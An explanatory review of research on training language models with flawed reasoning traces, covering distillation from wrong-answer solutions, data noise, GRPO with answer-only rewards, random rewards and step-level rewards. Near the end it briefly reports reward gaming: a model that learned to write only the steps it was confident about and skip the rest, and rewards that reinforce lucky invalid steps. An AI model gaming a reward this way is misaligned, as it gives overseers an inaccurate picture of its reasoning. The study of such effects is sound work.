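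The results for 70% and 100% may differ so much because the student can tolerate wrong digits only when enough of the content is right. If 70% of digits are redrawn at random from 0 to 9, a given digit is still right with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, while each wrong digit appears with probability 0.07. The right digit therefore remains the best guess, provided the student can infer it from the damaged text before it. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely, and the student can't learn any arithmetic from them.

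The last row is also hard to classify. Each replacement step was sensible and came from a correct solution, but it might put combinatorics into a geometry problem. Li and colleagues count this as damage to structure because the steps no longer follow from one another, but the steps are also irrelevant to the question, which is a fault of content. The student scored 11.6 points higher when the steps were shuffled, which kept the subject and destroyed only the order, than when they were replaced. Irrelevance probably explains much of that difference. Li and colleagues dropped the subtitle when they published the work in November 2025 as *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*.

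The students copied the outward signs of reasoning even when this did not improve their scores. After training on shuffled steps, over 92% of replies opened with a phrase such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. The student trained on steps from other problems would introduce a "Case 2" without a "Case 1". The student trained on solutions with two thirds of the steps deleted wrote nine times as much as before training and used words like "Wait" 45 times as often, but its average score, 53.5, was no better.

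Length and exploration seem to matter too. When Li and colleagues trained the student on short solutions to the same problems, its four scores averaged 43.8, about as low as with irrelevant steps. Its replies to AIME questions averaged 687 tokens, versus 15,902 after training on the long solutions.

### Errors that stay in place and errors that spread

Li and colleagues changed the digits after each solution was complete, so their random digits are like the static noise that Havrilla and Iyer studied in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*. In the pencil problem, with 3 boxes of 12 and 5 pencils given away, static noise might produce "3 × 12 = 38. 36 − 5 = 31." Dynamic noise carries the error into later steps, so the solution would read "3 × 12 = 38. 38 − 5 = 33."

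Havrilla and Iyer fine-tuned Pythia-410m, a small pretrained model, on 20,000 examples per task. With static noise, it learned addition perfectly even when 70% of the digits in every training trace were wrong, and failed only at 90%. Training with steps was much more robust than training on answers alone, where accuracy fell steadily towards zero as the share of examples with corrupted answers rose.

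Dynamic noise was harmful at lower levels. When finding the median of a list, the model could no longer reliably learn to divide by two once the noise intensity passed 0.3.

Deleting about three quarters of the lines from the addition traces lowered accuracy to around 60%, but deleting all of them brought it back to as much as 91%. A consistent format without steps was easier to learn than many different fragments of a procedure.

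Errors did much more harm in prompts than in fine-tuning data. When GPT-4 was prompted with six examples of the addition procedure, its accuracy fell steadily to zero as more of the examples contained wrong digits. Random errors largely cancel out across thousands of training examples, but six examples are too few to ensure this.

The amount of error differs greatly between these traces and typical solutions with wrong answers. At an intensity of 0.5, half of all new numbers in a trace are altered as the program calculates them, whereas a capable teacher might make one mistake and derive everything after it correctly. These results therefore may not mean that solutions with wrong answers are poor training data, even though an error must have spread to the end in most of them.

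### What a wrong answer reveals about the steps

Distillation filters solutions by their answers, and most studies of "incorrect" solutions sort them the same way. Their training sets therefore differ in whether the answers are right, which is only loosely related to whether the steps are valid.

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, give a good example. A student has to choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, and must take English and at least one of the two mathematics courses. The correct number of programmes is 9. There are 3 with both mathematics courses, 3 with algebra only and 3 with geometry only. Gemma-2-27B-IT, the teacher, wrote two solutions:

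| | Cases it counted | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First solution | Both mathematics courses; algebra "and another math course"; geometry "and another math course" | 3 + 3 + 3 | 9 (right) |
| Second solution | Both mathematics courses; algebra only; geometry only | 3 + 6 + 6 | 15 (wrong) |

The first solution counts the same case three times and reaches the right answer by luck. The second divides the problem correctly, and its one mistake is counting 6 ways to choose 2 courses from 3. A filter that checks only final answers would keep the first and discard the second, although the second is better reasoned.

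Chandra and colleagues read 10 solutions with right answers and 10 with wrong answers from this teacher. Four of the right-answer solutions had wrong reasoning, and six of the wrong-answer solutions had only minor problems. For a second teacher, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the counts were two and seven. The samples are tiny, but both suggest that a typical wrong-answer solution is largely sound.

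Some solutions marked wrong may be correct. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro classify the errors in 3,660 mathematics solutions marked wrong. It put 2,599 (71%) in a category called "Evaluation System", compared with 195 logical errors and 27 calculation errors. The category's name suggests a problem with the marking, such as a checker rejecting a right answer because of its form, in which case much of this "incorrect" data was correct.

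### Training on 25,778 incorrect solutions

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, report the largest retained gain. They took 3,000 competition-style problems and had Qwen3-4B solve each one 16 times, which produced 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect solutions. They then trained separate copies of four student models on each set. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests and on three tests of general knowledge, science and coding.

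| Student | Maths, untrained | Maths, correct | Maths, incorrect | Other, untrained | Other, correct | Other, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 | 17.1 | 23.5 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 27.4 | 37.3 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 23.7 | 34.7 | 34.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 31.3 |

Overall, students trained on incorrect solutions reached 97.7% of the mathematics accuracy of those trained on correct ones, and kept 94.7% of the gain. These figures also include runs with a second training objective, which minimises the sum of −p instead of −log p. The Llama student lost the most, keeping 79% of its gain in mathematics in the runs shown here.

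Incorrect solutions remained nearly as useful as correct ones in several variations of the experiment. With Gemma3-12B-it as the teacher, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 38.5% after training on correct solutions and 38.4% after training on incorrect ones. With long solutions from the teacher's thinking mode, the scores were 46.5% and 44.4%. Training on science questions instead of mathematics also raised Qwen3-4B-Base's mathematics score, from 19.1% to 44.6% with correct solutions and 43.7% with incorrect ones.

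Yu and colleagues propose a "behavioural hypothesis" to explain this, in which students mainly learn habits, such as breaking a problem into parts and sustaining a long derivation, and use them to organise knowledge they already have. A solution can demonstrate these habits even if one of its facts is wrong. One of their incorrect solutions evaluates the product 8/4 × 12/8 × … × 2008/2004. It correctly cancels nearly all the factors, but it starts and ends one term too late, so it gets 503/2 instead of 502.

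They tested the hypothesis in three ways, first by giving students their own training problems. A student that had memorised the false solutions should do badly on these, but the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 13.1% to 34.6%. However, the student trained on correct solutions reached only 36.4%. It evidently hadn't memorised the right answers, so there was little reason to expect the other student to memorise wrong ones, which could also vary between attempts.

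In the second test, they trained students only on problems those students could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts (444 problems for Qwen3-8B-Base and 643 for Qwen3-14B-Base). The gains were close to those from training on 3,000 random problems with a similar number of solutions. This is better evidence that the students weren't learning new mathematics, though a teacher's solution can use an unfamiliar method even for a problem the student can solve.

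The third test compared the students' internal vectors as they processed the same solutions. The student trained on correct solutions and the one trained on incorrect solutions had nearly identical vectors, which were quite different from those of the untrained model. This result fits the hypothesis, but it would also occur if both students had only learned the teacher's style.

Another of their measurements supports them more directly. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base was right in 6.9% of its attempts, but it got 50.5% of the problems right at least once in 16 attempts. Training on correct solutions raised these figures to 26.5% and 57.5%, and training on incorrect ones raised them to 25.9% and 56.1%. Training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes.

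The comparison is imperfectly matched because the incorrect set is 16% larger and must contain more solutions to hard problems, which the teacher failed at more often. Harder problems may be better training material, which would hide some of the harm from the errors. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their incorrect solutions are nearly correct, and that their conclusion applies best to isolated mistakes. They didn't test solutions whose reasoning breaks down completely.

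### Human, model-written and deliberately flawed solutions

Chandra and colleagues ran such a test. They also compared model-written solutions with correct human-written ones. For each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, they tried to select one solution with a right answer and one with a wrong answer from the same teacher, which reduces the difference in difficulty between the two sets.

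They also used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. For example, 50, 42, 63 and 86 can make 57 as (86 − 50) + 63 − 42. Countdown has no human-written solutions. The scores below are percentages. The untrained score is the better of the results with no examples and with four examples in the prompt.

| Task | Student | Untrained | Human, correct | Model, wrong answer | Model, right answer |
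|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 19 | 23 | 22 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53 | 56 | 53 | 52 |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | 6 | – | 16 | 36 |
| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | – | 21 | 38 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9 | – | 18 | 34 |

On MATH, Gemma and Llama scored higher after training on the teacher's wrong solutions than after training on correct human ones. The margin is small, and each figure is the best score at any point during training, which favors runs with erratic scores. Averaged over the whole run, Llama scored 15% with wrong solutions and 17% with human ones. The human solutions were also a weak baseline, since training on them worked no better than putting four examples in the prompt. Qwen, which started at 53%, didn't improve with the teacher's solutions, whether right or wrong.

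On Countdown, models trained on wrong solutions scored 0.16 to 0.21, and those trained on correct ones scored 0.34 to 0.38. Measured from the better untrained score, training on wrong solutions produced only 23% to 36% of the gain from training on correct ones. This is probably because a failed competition solution can contain a good method and one slip, whereas a failed Countdown solution never includes the combination that works. The models could still learn the rules and the answer format from wrong solutions, because Chandra and colleagues kept only those whose final answers obeyed the rules.

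They explain the MATH result partly by style. A student model learns more easily from text that resembles its own output, and human solutions resemble it less. They tested this by having the teacher paraphrase the human solutions without changing the mathematics. This raised Gemma-2-2B's score from 17% to 20% and Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%, higher than the 34% Gemma-2-9B reached with the teacher's own correct solutions. But the paraphrases were only slightly more predictable to the student, with a perplexity of 3.87 instead of 4.00. In the published example, the paraphrase also ends with the exact answer phrase that the prompt requests, which the human version lacks, so some of the gain may come from formatting.

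*The Quality-Utility Paradox*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, found that small models could learn less from a stronger model's polished solutions than from their own, even when the polished solutions were rated higher in quality.

In their last experiment, Chandra and colleagues separated style from validity. They asked the teacher for completely flawed solutions and mixed these with its correct ones. In one problem, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the question is how many lemons make 4 gallons. The correct answer is 3. The flawed solution multiplies the ratio of lemons to gallons by the square root of 24, later divides by the cube root of 4, and arrives at 9.26. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B on MATH, along with the student's loss at the start of training, which is lower for text that the student predicts better.

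| Training solutions | Accuracy | Starting loss |
|---|---|---|
| Human, correct | 17 | 0.86 |
| Model, right answers | 23 | 0.57 |
| Model, ordinary wrong answers | 19 | 0.58 |
| 25% deliberately flawed | 18 | 0.55 |
| 50% deliberately flawed | 14 | 0.59 |
| 75% deliberately flawed | 12 | 0.58 |
| 100% deliberately flawed | 8 | 0.59 |

All the model-written sets were about equally predictable, but accuracy fell from 23% to 8% as the reasoning got worse. Before fine-tuning, the student scored 12% without examples, so training on a fully flawed set was worse than no training. Training on ordinary wrong-answer solutions lowered accuracy by only 4 points, about as much as making a quarter of the solutions absurd. This is the clearest evidence that wrong-answer solutions do little harm because so much of the reasoning in them is sound.

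### Keeping or discarding the wrong answers

Several other studies conclude that developers shouldn't discard wrong solutions. In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) built artificial traces that imitate the style of successful reasoning. Training on these traces improved student models even when the traces were altered to reach wrong answers. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that students trained on the versions with correct answers did better. In its own experiments, students learned more from unfiltered solutions than from only those with correct answers.

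Tian and colleagues found a much larger effect outside the subject of the training data. They trained models on either right or wrong mathematics solutions, using equal numbers of each. Neither kind was consistently better on mathematics tests, but the models trained on wrong solutions scored 10 to 15 points higher on tests of general reasoning. The researchers think varied mistakes keep a model from overfitting to a few standard solution patterns.

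Answer format may explain such large gaps. Before training, their Llama student scored 0.5% on a multiple-choice test, far below chance, so the scores must depend heavily on whether a model states its answer in the expected form. When the training data came from MMLU instead, where Gemini classed 47% of the errors as logical, all four Qwen students scored 2 to 5 points higher on general reasoning after training on correct solutions than on flawed ones.

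In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on trimmed versions of its own traces to shorten its reasoning. Training on all 1,000 traces gave 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on HMMT 2025, another competition test. Training on only the 421 traces with correct answers gave 43.3% and 33.3%. They conclude that wrong traces teach useful habits, but the unfiltered set was more than twice as large, and they did not test 421 traces chosen at random. The filter also removed most of the very long traces, so the sets differed in length and probably in difficulty.

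The scores are not very reliable. Each test has 30 problems, so the gaps are only two and six questions. In the main results, which average 16 attempts per problem, what appears to be the same model scored 32.7% on HMMT 2025 with the full method, not 53.3%. Before this training, the model had scored 73.3% on AIME 2025, so training on either set lowered its score on that test.

Yu and colleagues' experiment mixing correct and incorrect solutions is more useful in practice, although adding the incorrect solutions also increased the amount of data. When fine-tuned on only 512 correct solutions, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 20.4% in mathematics, and adding five times as many incorrect ones raised this to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of correct solutions grew.

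## Reinforcement learning after training on faulty reasoning

Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning could undo habits that the student model picked up from flawed solutions. It could also strengthen those habits, because the usual reward depends only on the final answer.

### How GRPO rewards a lucky mistake

Most of the experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. It handles each question in four steps:

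1. The model writes a group of attempts, often 8 or 16.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward, for instance 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The program compares each reward with the group's average. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. Training makes every token of an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative.

In the notation of Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, the advantage of attempt i in a group of G is

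Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁ … r_G)) / std(r₁ … r_G)

where rᵢ is its reward and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all the attempts are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. A further rule, called clipping, removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than roughly a quarter in one update.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the problem about a teacher who has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 5 pencils. Its rewards average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

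| Attempt | Steps | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 5 = 31 | 31 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 3 + 12 = 15, 15 − 5 = 31 | 31 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | 3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 5 = 32 | 32 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 3 + 12 = 15, 15 − 5 = 10 | 10 | 0 | −1 |

Attempt 2 gets the same reward as attempt 1, so training strengthens the false step 15 − 5 = 31 as much as the true step 36 − 5 = 31. Attempt 3 uses the right method and contains only one slip, but its advantage is as low as that of attempt 4.

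Rewarding only the final answer can still favour valid steps indirectly. Attempts 2 and 4 both start with 3 + 12 = 15, but one makes that step more likely and the other makes it less likely, so the effects cancel. In a larger group, attempts that start with 3 × 12 = 36 should succeed more often, so that step would become more likely overall. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) found such overlaps between attempts in all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six. Whether a faulty step spreads should therefore depend on how often it leads to a right answer.

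### Recovery from corrupted solutions

In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (supervised fine-tuning), Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, on damaged GSM8K solutions and then trained them with GRPO. To make the damage realistic, they sorted 601 of the model's own wrong solutions by type of error, and six types covered 93.5% of them.

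One problem illustrates all six. Two thirds of the students in a class have brown eyes, half of those students have black hair, and 6 students have both. The sound solution is that 6 × 2 = 12 students have brown eyes, so the class has 12 × 3/2 = 18 students.

| Error | Corrupted steps |
|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 6 × 2 = 10.4, 10.4 × 3/2 = 15.6 |
| Invented number | 8 × 2 = 16, 16 × 3/2 = 24 |
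| Wrong operation | 6 × 2 = 12, 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 |
| Misplaced number | 6 × 2 = 12, 2 × 3/2 = 3 |
| Added step | 6 × 2 × 6 = 72, 72 × 3/2 = 108 |
| Missing step | 6 × 2 = 12, 12 × 3 = 36 |

A program put the error in either the first or the last equation and carried it through to the end. Misra and colleagues also varied whether the steps, the answer or both were wrong, and corrupted between 10% and 100% of the training examples. Including one uncorrupted set for comparison, there were 361 configurations. They also tried tiny sets of three-line examples. In one of the false examples, the problem is 655 + 115, the reasoning gives the sum as 26, and the answer is 26.

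The scores are pass@2, which counts a question as solved if at least one of two attempts is right, so they are higher than ordinary accuracy would be.

| Fine-tuning data | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.00 |
| Sound GSM8K solutions | 43.61 | 60.71 |
| All solutions corrupted (average) | 13.80 | about 60 |
| Eight true three-line sums | – | 60.93 |
| Eight false three-line sums | – | 69.30 |

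The worst configuration scored almost zero before GRPO. After GRPO, no configuration scored more than 1.83 points below the model first fine-tuned on sound solutions. Fine-tuning on sound solutions before GRPO improved on GRPO alone, and even the worst configuration achieved 93% of that improvement.

Before GRPO, accuracy fell most when the training solutions had correct steps and only the final answer was wrong. These examples teach a student model to finish a sound solution with the wrong number, so part of the collapse had little to do with reasoning. A reward for right answers easily corrects this. The other corrupted solutions each had a single planted error, and the arithmetic after it was usually consistent, which left much of their structure sound.

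Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches the form of a solution and reinforcement learning teaches the reasoning. Form did affect the scores, because an answer counted only if it followed a particular marker, and the model trained with GRPO alone wrote badly formatted solutions. With 32 attempts per question, that model solved 80.1%, less than 10 points behind the other models. It could evidently solve most of the problems, but not reliably in the required format.

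Training on eight false sums led to a score of 69.30%, 8 points higher than training on eight true ones, but the gap probably reflects chance differences between training runs, since there is no obvious reason why false sums should prepare a model better. Still, nearly all the three-line sets, which had between 8 and 256 examples, led to better results than any of the 361 sets of full solutions. Misra and colleagues suggest that long training on GSM8K solutions narrows the range of methods the model tries during GRPO.

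They also found almost no correlation between scores before and after GRPO, and infer that developers may not need to filter their fine-tuning data so strictly. But most scores after GRPO were so close together that there was little variation to predict. The experiment covers one small model and one easy task. It also measured only final answers, so it doesn't establish that GRPO repaired the steps.

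### Random rewards and existing skills

GRPO may have mostly drawn out skills that OLMo-2-1B already had, and researchers studying "spurious rewards" disagree about how far this can go. Shao and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to test problems in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated calculations, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs that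 random rewards brought out memorised answers in Qwen models but not in LLaMA or OLMo. Memorisation may not be the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards with clipping mainly change how confident the model is in what it would already write. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model on strings of random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with a mathematics instruction. The paper proposes that random rewards can help when the prompt already leads the model to useful behaviour. Under all these explanations, a gain in accuracy after reinforcement learning is weak evidence that the rewards taught the model to reason.

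### Better paths with fewer valid traces

In Valmeekam and colleagues' maze experiments, researchers can check the models' steps as well as their answers. The team trained models on valid or swapped search traces, then applied GRPO with 10,000 new mazes and 16 attempts per maze. The table shows percentages before and after GRPO.

| Training mazes and traces | Test mazes | Accuracy | Valid traces among correct answers |
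|---|---|---|---|
| SF-style, valid | SF-style | 56.2 → 89.1 | 81.1 → 43.4 |
| SF-style, valid | Drunkard | 62.1 → 91.2 | 85.2 → 45.7 |
| SF-style, swapped | SF-style | 89.1 → 98.5 | 0 → 0 |
| Wilson, valid | Wilson | 79.9 → 89.6 | 97.1 → 98.2 |
| Wilson, valid | DFS | 54.0 → 62.4 | 87.4 → 92.9 |
| Wilson, swapped | Wilson | 83.3 → 99.5 | 0 → 0 |
| Wilson, swapped | DFS | 52.6 → 81.9 | 0 → 0 |

In the second half of training, the model must have stopped writing valid traces for some SF-style mazes that it had previously solved with them. Multiplying accuracy by validity shows that it solved 46% of all SF-style test mazes with a valid trace before GRPO, 54% halfway through and 39% at the end. The fall in the first row's percentage therefore can't be due only to the model solving additional, harder mazes with invalid traces.

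The kind of error also changed. Across all five types of test maze, malformed traces fell from 31% to 22% of outputs, while traces that closed a cell missing from the open list rose from 18% to 40%. Skipping some "create" entries would cause the second error, and the path might still be correct, but Valmeekam and colleagues didn't test whether this was the cause.

GRPO doesn't always make traces worse. The model trained on valid Wilson traces solved 78% of Wilson mazes with a valid trace before GRPO and 88% after, which accounts for nearly all of its improvement. Nearly all its successful attempts already had valid traces, so rewarding success also rewarded validity. About a fifth of the SF-style model's successes, however, had invalid traces that GRPO could reinforce. Models trained on a mixture of valid and swapped traces roughly fit this explanation. Validity on Wilson mazes rose from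 84.9% to 91.9% when a quarter of the traces were swapped, but fell from 30.3% to 13.2% when three quarters were.

The swapped Wilson model finished almost 10 points ahead of the model trained on valid traces, so irrelevant traces did not hinder reinforcement learning on this task. Valmeekam and colleagues report no GRPO results for a model trained without traces, so how much the irrelevant traces helped is unknown.

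### What answer-only rewards do to ordinary reasoning

In written mathematics, rewards based only on the final answer seem to leave many solutions with flawed reasoning. Ding and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to check solutions with correct answers from three models and found faulty steps in 20% to 40% of them. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with answer-only rewards, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers reached through faulty steps stayed at about 30%. Samineni (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, found that reinforcement learning reduced errors in individual steps without necessarily making the whole solution valid or correct. In *GRACE* (2026), which tests whether each step agrees with a supplied text, training with an answer reward improved a 1.7-billion-parameter model's task score but lowered its faithfulness score from 67.7 to 63.6.

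*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) is the main evidence on the other side. It trained a model on logical deductions, rewarding it only for correct answers, then used a theorem prover to check the statements in solutions with right answers. Only 10.6% of these solutions failed a strict test of whether the reasoning supported the answer, and some of those were probably sound arguments that skipped a step.

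These results may differ because some tasks make it easier to reach a right answer by luck. Ding and colleagues' figures support this. After answer-only training, 45.7% of a 32-billion-parameter model's correct answers on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test, had flawed reasoning. The figure was 10.9% on AIME 2025, where a guess has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right.

### Rewards for valid steps

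A developer can also reward the steps directly. Ding and colleagues trained a small model to find the first faulty step in a solution, and used it to reduce the reward for right answers reached through flawed steps. A right answer with sound steps earns 1, a right answer with a flawed step earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1. In the pencil example, the advantages become +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90, so training still slightly encourages the flawed attempt. If attempt 3 had also reached the right answer through sound steps, the flawed attempt's advantage would be −0.30.

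This design lets the model learn from correct answers reached through faulty reasoning while it rarely produces sound solutions, then discourages such answers once sound solutions outnumber wrong ones. In an earlier trial, Ding and colleagues treated these answers as complete failures from the start. The model improved more slowly at first but eventually overtook the one rewarded only on its final answers.

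Three other comparisons used different rewards:

- *PRIME* (2026) gave a reward only if the answer was right and a large model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged the reasoning sound. It used PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO derives.
- Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, rewarded the proportion of steps that matched the calculations in GSM8K's reference solutions.
- Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLogic*, had a model argue separately that a statement was true, false or undecidable. The proof checker Lean tested the first two arguments, and each of the three received its own reward.

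| Study and model | Accuracy, answer reward | Accuracy, with step reward | Effect on the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B | 51.0 | 54.8 | Flawed share of correct AIME 2024 solutions fell from 15.5% to 7.1% |
| *PRIME*, Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.1 | 41.7 | Not reported |
| *PRIME*, Qwen3-14B-Base | 43.2 | 47.1 | Not reported |
| Palandye and colleagues, Qwen2.5-0.5B, steps only | 53.8 | 63.7 | Valid solutions fell from 40% to 22% |
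| Palandye and colleagues, 90% steps, 10% answer | 53.8 | 61.1 | Valid solutions rose from 40% to 60% |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 92.7 | 93.7 | Not reported |

Step rewards raised accuracy in all these comparisons, but they didn't always make the steps more valid. Under the step-only reward, only 10 of 45 solutions were valid, compared with 18 under the answer reward, although Palandye and colleagues say in their summary that the step-only reward made reasoning more valid. The model wrote long chains that contained many correct calculations but contradicted themselves. The mixed reward did best on validity, though 45 questions is a small sample. A different mixture, with only 10% of the weight on steps, lowered accuracy to 49.3%. The step reward also gave the model information from the reference solutions, so part of the accuracy gain may come from that extra supervision.

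Ding and colleagues have better evidence that accuracy and reasoning can both improve, but it isn't conclusive. Qwen3-32B judged the final solutions and had also labelled the training data for their error detector, so the model may partly have learned to produce solutions that Qwen3-32B rates highly. When people checked 60 solutions with correct answers from each model, they found 15 flawed solutions after answer-only training and 9 after the new method. This agrees with the direction of Qwen3-32B's judgments, but the difference could be due to chance. *GRACE* also reports that adding a step reward improved task scores and faithfulness, and *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) reports better accuracy and more checkable reasoning when models trained on formally verified proofs.

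Chen and colleagues' gain of one point is only about 16 questions out of 1,700. Random rewards raised the same model's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.9%, and true answer rewards raised it only slightly further, to 92.7%, so this test leaves little room to measure the value of any reward. However, accuracy fell to 72.8% when the researchers swapped the step rewards of the "true" and "false" arguments.

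Other attempts failed. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried several ways of dividing solutions into steps and scoring them, with three model sizes and two datasets, and none helped. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), adding a reward for faithful reasoning to the one for correct answers stopped correctness from improving. Ding and colleagues also tried rewarding the proportion of correct steps before the first error, but their model learned to write only the steps it was confident about and skip the rest.

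Scoring steps can also use up computation that would otherwise go into more training. One common method estimates a step's value by having the model finish the solution from that point several times and counting the right answers. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), these extra attempts made up 91% of generated tokens, so the same budget allowed 50 updates instead of 584. The method also scores a step by its success rate, so an invalid step that often leads to the right answer still gets a high reward.
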